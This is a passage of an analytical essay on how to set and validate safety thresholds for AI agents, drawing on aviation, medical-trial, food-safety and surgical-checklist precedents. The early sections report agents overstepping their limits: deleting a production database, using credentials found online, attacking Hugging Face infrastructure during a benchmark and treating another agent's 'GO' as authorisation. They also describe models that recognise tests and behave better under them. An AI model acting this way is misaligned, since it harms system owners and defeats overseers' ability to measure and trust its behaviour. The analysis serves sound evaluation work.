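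| Detection | Within minutes, but after the deletion | About two months at OpenAI; missed by the government | Six days after the intrusion, with signs since May |

A better token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whatever the model decided. Faster detection would not have helped there, because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds, but it could have stopped the Hugging Face agents in May or June. A release checklist would have come too late in both OpenAI cases, because neither agent was being considered for release. A company that wants to cover such cases needs conditions for starting a test as well as for launching a product.

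A checklist can keep its thresholds, but it should score actions instead of refusals. A rule such as "never use a credential that the task didn't supply" would have applied in the PocketOS and Hugging Face cases, where agents used login details they had found online. "Treat a denial of access as final" would have applied in the Medicare portal case. A test of these rules has to give the agent a reason to break them, by blocking the permitted route and leaving a token where the agent can find it.

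ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. This suggests that the shop should include cases its agent can't complete by permitted means, because an agent that always has an easy way to succeed has little reason to break a rule. One such case is a customer whose old card is closed and who won't accept store credit, at an hour when no staff are available.

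The result also depends on when the test ends. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A tester who stopped at the pause would have counted a refusal. Other agents declined to take part, but an average doesn't show the risk from a large group. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the line, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 percent. The actual agents also shared what they found, so one success could help all the others.

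### Why a good score may not carry over

The PocketOS agent met a situation that its rules didn't cover, and real customers will create more such situations than any test set contains. The software around the model matters too, as it did in the chemistry tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions around the model.

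This is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, although OpenAI made the measurement itself and the word "can" suggests a favourable case. It is also a warning for a shop that connects the same model to its own tools. If a model breaks a rule in 0.05 percent of runs inside the developer's product, a 100-fold difference would mean 5 percent without the product's protections.

An agent that performed well can also get worse when its model is replaced. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent's workflow. A newer model may score higher on every public benchmark and still do worse with instructions tuned for the old one.

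A score can also mislead because some models can recognise a test and behave differently, as the UK AI Security Institute suspected of Astra. Suppose a model recognises a share *t* of test cases and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks it at rate *p* whenever it doesn't recognise a test. The measured violation rate is then

$$(1-t) \times p$$

If the agent recognises 80 percent of the test cases (*t* = 80 percent), a true failure rate of 1 percent shows up as 0.2 percent in the test. The agent would then pass the shop's test of 300 red-line requests about 55 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under the ordinary calculation. The shop would have to multiply its upper bound of 1 percent by five, to 5 percent. If the agent recognised every case, a clean result would put no upper bound on its failure rate with customers.

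The shop has no easy way to measure *t*. But it can make test orders look like real ones, with ordinary names and plausible histories, and put a few in the agent's live queue with the payments blocked downstream. If the agent behaves noticeably worse there than in the formal test, the formal score overstates how well it behaves.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Some ExploitGym agents read the test's published paper and source code and concluded that finding the hidden code wouldn't be enough to pass. In many cases, this led them to continue attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the hidden code. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the extra check they expected. A test can therefore provoke behaviour that customers would never see, as well as hide behaviour that they would see.

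### What incident reports leave out

An incident report shows that a failure can happen but not how often, because it doesn't include the number of times agents did similar work without trouble. One deleted database in 10,000 comparable sessions would be alarming, while one in 100 million might compare well with human engineers. Nobody outside the companies concerned can calculate which figure is closer to the true rate for coding agents, and each company sees only its own share of the use.

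The public also hears about only some incidents. Crane's post had 6 million views within a few days, but a founder who quietly restored a backup would have left no public record. The Medicare case became known because OpenAI reviewed its own agents' activity and eventually told the government. A developer that never did such a review would have had fewer known incidents, so counting incidents can penalise the companies with the best monitoring.

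Incidents also attract coverage because they are novel. The Medicare intrusion made international news mainly because an AI agent had done it. The harm known so far is minor compared with that of the earlier Australian breaches Cyprus Mail mentions alongside it, including one at the telephone company Optus that exposed the data of 9.5 million customers.

Public databases of incidents inherit these problems and can add errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that mentions significant data loss. According to Financial Express, Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. A press report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday 25 April", but 25 April was a Saturday.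 Crane wrote that day that the deletion happened "yesterday," which suggests Friday 24 April. The wrong date is harmless, but a researcher who ranked incidents by severity from the first version of each story would rank this one too high.

The shop's own records can be much better than news reports. The shop knows how many refunds its agent has handled, and staff can recheck a random sample of them each week, including cases where nobody complained. Rechecking two hundred cases a month would let the shop estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, which news reports don't show because they leave out the total number of cases.

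### What a proper comparison would take

To find out whether a checklist reduces harm, researchers would need to compare agents that passed with agents that didn't, doing similar work with similar permissions. They would also need the number of tasks each agent handled and an equally thorough search for failures in both groups. Companies that seek certificates may already be more careful, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They may also seek certificates because their agents do riskier work, which would make it look less effective.

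A company with many agents could avoid this by choosing at random which ones get a new checklist first. With 40 agents, for example, it could start with 20 and compare the two groups until the other 20 get the checklist too. The people who classify the failures shouldn't know which group an agent belongs to.

Rare failures make such a study large. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the failure rates in the two groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

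$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{r_1+r_2}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

tasks. If unchecked agents cause 2 serious failures per 10,000 tasks and the checklist halves that, each group needs about 235,000 tasks. This assumes that failures are independent. Because they cluster in particular agents, 235,000 tasks from three agents would be much weaker evidence than the same number from thirty.

Even a clear result in favour of the checklist wouldn't justify its numbers, because the benefit might come from the repairs and tighter permissions it prompts. To test a 95 percent floor, researchers would need the actual scores and later failures of individual agents, including some that scored below the floor. Those agents normally never launch, but a company could let them handle small, reversible jobs, such as refunds under 10 euros that staff review the same day. AIUC may be able to start sooner, because it arranges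 both tests and insurance and could compare scores with claims. That comparison would still miss customers whom an agent wrongly turned away.

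## How other industries set thresholds and tested checklists

Some older industries have compared results with and without a checklist, and others show how to derive a threshold or fix one in advance.

### One catastrophe per billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliner makers to show that any system failure likely to kill several people is "extremely improbable". As a number, that means about one occurrence per billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reached it in these steps:

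| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | About 1 per million flight hours | Experience, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | About 10 percent | A rough estimate |
| Number of system failures that could be catastrophic | At most 100 | An assumption |
| Share of the total allowed to each failure | Equal | Convenience |

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

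The accident rate is the closest thing to data in this calculation. The regulators introduced the figure of 100 because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft had proved, in the FAA's words, "onerous and somewhat impractical". If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures instead of 100, and each occurred at exactly the permitted rate, systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours, which is the rate the original estimate gave for all causes together. The first step also involves a policy choice, because it treats the accident rate of the time as the highest that society should accept.

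The FAA's well-known figure is therefore partly convention. Unlike with a bare "95 percent," though, anyone can see which part to dispute. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under its guidance have long been acceptably safe in service, although that record supports the whole method and not the number by itself.

The method has three features that agent checklists mostly lack. The permitted failure rate falls with severity, from about $10^{-3}$ per hour for a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload to $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. And meeting the permitted rate isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

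A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could use the same arithmetic. If it handles 100,000 requests a year and accepts ten forbidden refunds, its limit is 1 in 10,000 requests. If it knows of five ways the agent could send a forbidden refund, each gets an allowance of 1 in 50,000. The list of five is the weak point, because an agent that reads free text from strangers can fail in ways nobody has listed. With a flight control system, engineers can work through the functions and ask what happens when each one fails.

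The FAA's approach to hidden failures is easier to transfer. A backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection, so manufacturers should first try to make such failures visible. Where they can't, one acceptable limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000. The software gates in the airline customer-service tests had this problem, because a gate that crashed let every command through. If the shop's payment lock breaks on average once in 1,000 days, the shop would have to test it daily to meet the FAA's limit.

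The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake, so it requires manufacturers to check that a warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably respond in time. The same caution applies to the refund shop's break-even floor, which is based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong payments.

### Why testing can't establish the number

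Software made the target much harder to verify. Metal parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails only when a particular combination of inputs triggers a mistake that was in it from the start.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a rate ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. For the FAA's figure, the zero-failure formula requires about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one copy.

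*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in terms of how confident an observer can be. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be equally confident of a billion failure-free hours, that person would first have to observe a billion.

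In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour means about a one in ten chance that the failure ever happens. Littlewood and Strigini therefore don't conclude that the target is absurd. It is a sensible policy goal for one system among many, even though no feasible test can show that a system meets it.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Large faults show up early and small ones late, so each repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less than the one before. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took almost 12 times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the program can give confidence that it hasn't.

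Engineers have tried building several versions of a program and taking the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But people who solve the same hard problem tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. AI graders share mistakes in much the same way, so a shop that adds a second model to approve refunds can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

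Agents have one advantage over flight software, because testers can send them requests much faster than customers do. Butler and Finelli's waiting times depend on how often a system receives input. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs per second, and nobody can test it much faster than it flies. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 16 days. If ten customers a day ask a refund agent for something forbidden, 3,000 tests cover about ten months of such requests, and the shop can run many of the tests in parallel.

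The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. The same doubt now holds up agent testing.

### What regulators rely on instead

For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies heavily on "development assurance". Manufacturers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. After a modification, the manufacturer has to assess how it affects the original safety analysis, even if it finds no effect.

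Littlewood and Strigini have long been unhappy with this arrangement. Their paraphrase of DO-178B, the software standard at the time, was that regulators demand a very low failure probability, can't verify it, and so accept another method that doesn't establish it either. A good development process is weaker evidence than it seems. If a process has produced ten good systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the eleventh is good is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. As of 2011, they had still found little hard evidence about how much the prescribed practices help.

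The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ each time it was called on. A newer reactor design required $10^{-9}$, but the ability to check such a figure had not improved to match. A checklist for AI agents can likewise raise a threshold from 99 percent to 99.9 without any better way to check that an agent meets it.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems should begin operation under a less demanding requirement, and that society should then decide openly whether the risk is acceptable. For a refund agent, this would mean starting with small payment limits and stating an honest estimate of the risk beside them.

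There is also less process evidence for agents than for aircraft software. Aviation engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for the weights of a language model. Engineers can do it for a payment lock, which is ordinary software. The strongest lesson aviation has for agents seems to be that the severe red lines should go in the part of the system where conventional assurance works.

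### Thresholds fixed before a medical trial

IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It gives its result without a doctor reading the images, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether a machine could do this alone. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind its authorisation.

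The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The researchers set endpoints of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity before the trial and discussed them with the FDA. They also locked the software, so nobody could adjust it once results came in.

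They treated the two measures differently because a missed case can lead to someone losing their sight, whereas a false alarm sends a healthy person to an eye doctor. Eye doctors in earlier studies had also found only 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases judged by the same kind of standard. These are reasons to set a fairly high limit on sensitivity and a somewhat lower one on specificity, but they aren't specific enough to favour 85 over 84 or 88, so the exact figures probably involved judgement and negotiation.

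Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Ordinary clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training. An independent reading centre graded separate, better images taken by expert photographers. Because the disease is uncommon in such patients, the researchers recruited some at higher risk, who made up about half of the 198 participants in the analysis who had the disease. A shop does something similar when it adds forbidden requests that rarely appear in its ordinary queue.

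| | Endpoint fixed in advance | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85 percent | 87.2 percent | 81.8 to 91.2 percent |
| Specificity | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent | 88.3 to 92.7 percent |

The system passed, but the interval for its sensitivity extends well below the 85 percent endpoint. It caught 173 of 198 cases and would have needed to catch about 179 for the whole interval to be above 85 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the system finds most cases, but much weaker evidence that its true sensitivity exceeds 85 percent.

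Abràmoff and colleagues calculated how missing data could have affected their result. They could fully analyse 819 participants, and 40 of the others had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, which is below the endpoint but still high enough to rule out the level they had defined in advance as inferior. Test reports for agents rarely include the equivalent calculation for runs that crashed or that graders discarded.

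In the trial's clinics, the system's sensitivity was ten points lower than the 97 percent an almost identical system had reached on a laboratory dataset. Clinic staff took poorer pictures, and the reading centre's images covered more of the retina than the system's did.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system in ordinary use on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. It gave a result for 63.4 percent of them, compared with 96.1 percent in the trial. Staff couldn't get any picture for one patient in ten, and the system rejected the pictures for about one in four.

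The German team had changed the procedure, which explains much of the gap. It never used drops to widen the pupils, though nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had needed them, and it didn't let staff retake a picture that the system had rejected. Results also depended on who took the pictures, with one nurse failing to get images from 15.8 percent of her patients and another from 3.3 percent. When the system gave a result, it matched the eye doctors' severity grade for 54.2 percent of patients, and most of its errors overstated the severity. The hospital's patients and reference examination differed from the trial's, so these results don't refute the trial, but they do mean that its figures can't be assumed to hold under a different procedure.

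A system's measured sensitivity can depend on how a case is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which a version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91 percent under one set of grading criteria and 68 percent under another. The same system would have passed or failed a threshold of 85 percent sensitivity depending on which criteria the graders used.

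An agent's owner can copy most of this design by setting fixed measures and limits, locking the version, letting ordinary staff run the system, and having outsiders grade it. The owner should also set a minimum for how many cases the agent completes. Otherwise, the owner could report excellent accuracy on the easy two thirds while the agent hands the rest to staff.

But the trial tested one narrow question about a product that didn't change. A company that updates its agent every month would need a new trial every month, and for many of an agent's tasks no reading centre could supply a right answer. A medical trial of this kind is also of little help in working out how to test against fraud, because retinas don't adapt to avoid detection.

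### Zero tolerance in baby formula

Some food safety rules resemble the shop's ban on forbidden refunds. The European Commission's Regulation 2073/2005, which limits bacteria in food, allows no *Salmonella* in powdered infant formula. It defines this as no detection in 30 samples of 25 grams each from a batch. If any sample tests positive, the batch fails, and the company has to withdraw or recall it if it is already on sale.

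Twenty-five grams is roughly the powder in one large bottle. If one in 100 of these portions were contaminated at random, 30 samples would miss the contamination about 74 percent of the time. If one in ten were contaminated, they would still miss it about 4 percent of the time. Bacteria often clump together, which makes them harder to find than if they were spread at random. Passing the test therefore means that no *Salmonella* was found in 750 grams sampled in a prescribed way, which doesn't guarantee that a particular tin is free of it.

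Regulators know this, so they use sampling to check a system of prevention, in which factories identify where contamination could get in and control those points. The limits also depend on who will eat the food. For *Listeria* in many ready-to-eat foods, the regulation permits up to 100 bacteria per gram while the product is on sale, but for foods meant for infants it again requires no detection, this time in ten samples.

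The refund agent's release rule has the same form. It allows no forbidden refunds in 300 new requests and, like the law, sets in advance what happens after a failure.

Agents differ from tinned food in how much can change after the test. A sealed tin changes little once inspectors have sampled its batch, but an agent may get a new model the following week. And while bacteria don't seek out the tins that nobody checked, fraudsters will look for the requests that the testers missed.

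### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the instruments. The checklist has no performance thresholds.

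*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared deaths and complications at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Governments and hospitals quickly adopted the checklist, and in 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced them.

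| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5 and 0.8 percent | 0.71 and 0.65 percent |
| Complications before and after | 11.0 and 7.0 percent | 3.86 and 3.82 percent |

The change in deaths in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the odds of dying ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. This is consistent with a modest benefit, which would matter a great deal across a whole province, but it rules out anything like the halving in the first study.

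Part of the explanation is probably that the hospitals had different death rates to begin with. In the first study, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the four lower-income sites, but only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at the four richer ones. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate than even the richer group, and many of them presumably already followed most of the steps on the checklist.

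The eight hospitals also had local teams who introduced the checklist, trained the staff and told them where they were falling short, whereas in Ontario it came largely as a requirement. Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick "team has discussed the expected blood loss" when no discussion has taken place. If that happened often, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring a form rather than of doing the checks on it.

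The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, the percentages correspond to only about 56 deaths before and 32 after, and people tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching them. The Ontario study had no control group either, but it is the better guide to what a mandate will do because its sample was far larger and it covered nearly every hospital, while the first study covered eight that had agreed to take part.

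A company that buys a checklist for its agents is often in Ontario's position. The form comes from outside, someone senior requires it, and the team already does the obvious things. In that case the company should expect a small benefit, and if its compliance figures are near perfect, it should look into how people fill in the form. The benefit is likely to be larger for a company that has never tested its agent or checked its permissions, because the checklist will make it do something new.

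The numerical results from surgical checklists are hard to apply to AI agents because surgical teams repeat the checklist for each patient. A pause before the first cut can catch that patient's problem. A release checklist is run only once, and the agent may then handle thousands of cases. A check before each large payment would be closer to what surgical teams do.

### Cyber Essentials and careful firms

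Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate for organisations, is a closer comparison for AI agents because it deals with attackers. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware defences, and prompt software updates. For the basic level, an organisation completes a questionnaire about itself and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems.

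One unusually practical threshold in the scheme requires companies to install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days of release. The exact figure is a convention, but an assessor can check compliance against a log, and having some limit makes sense because attackers begin to exploit many flaws soon after they become public. "Revoke an agent's unused access within 14 days" would be a similar rule, and much easier to verify than a refusal rate.

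The UK government promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with its controls in place make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme's 2024 impact evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews with organisations that use it, most of which thought well of it. Insurance claims are a better measure than opinions because they record losses, but the firms that chose certification were probably more careful to begin with.

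This effect can be very large. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms a year, careless firms make 10, and the certificate changes nothing. If every certified firm is careful and only one in ten of the others is, the certified firms will make 1 claim per 100 and the rest about 9, so certified firms will make 89 percent fewer claims. Cyber Essentials very likely prevents some claims, because unpatched software is a common way for attackers to get in, but we can't tell how many from the 92 percent figure.

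A fairer comparison would follow the same firms before and after certification, or look at suppliers that got the certificate only because a customer or a government contract required it. Carefulness had less to do with why those suppliers were certified. Insurers and certifiers of AI agents will soon be able to publish impressive claims figures, and buyers should ask them for this kind of comparison. It will be harder to make than for Cyber Essentials, whose five controls stay useful from one year to the next, because an agent certified in the spring may have a different model, new tools and wider permissions by the time it causes its first claim.
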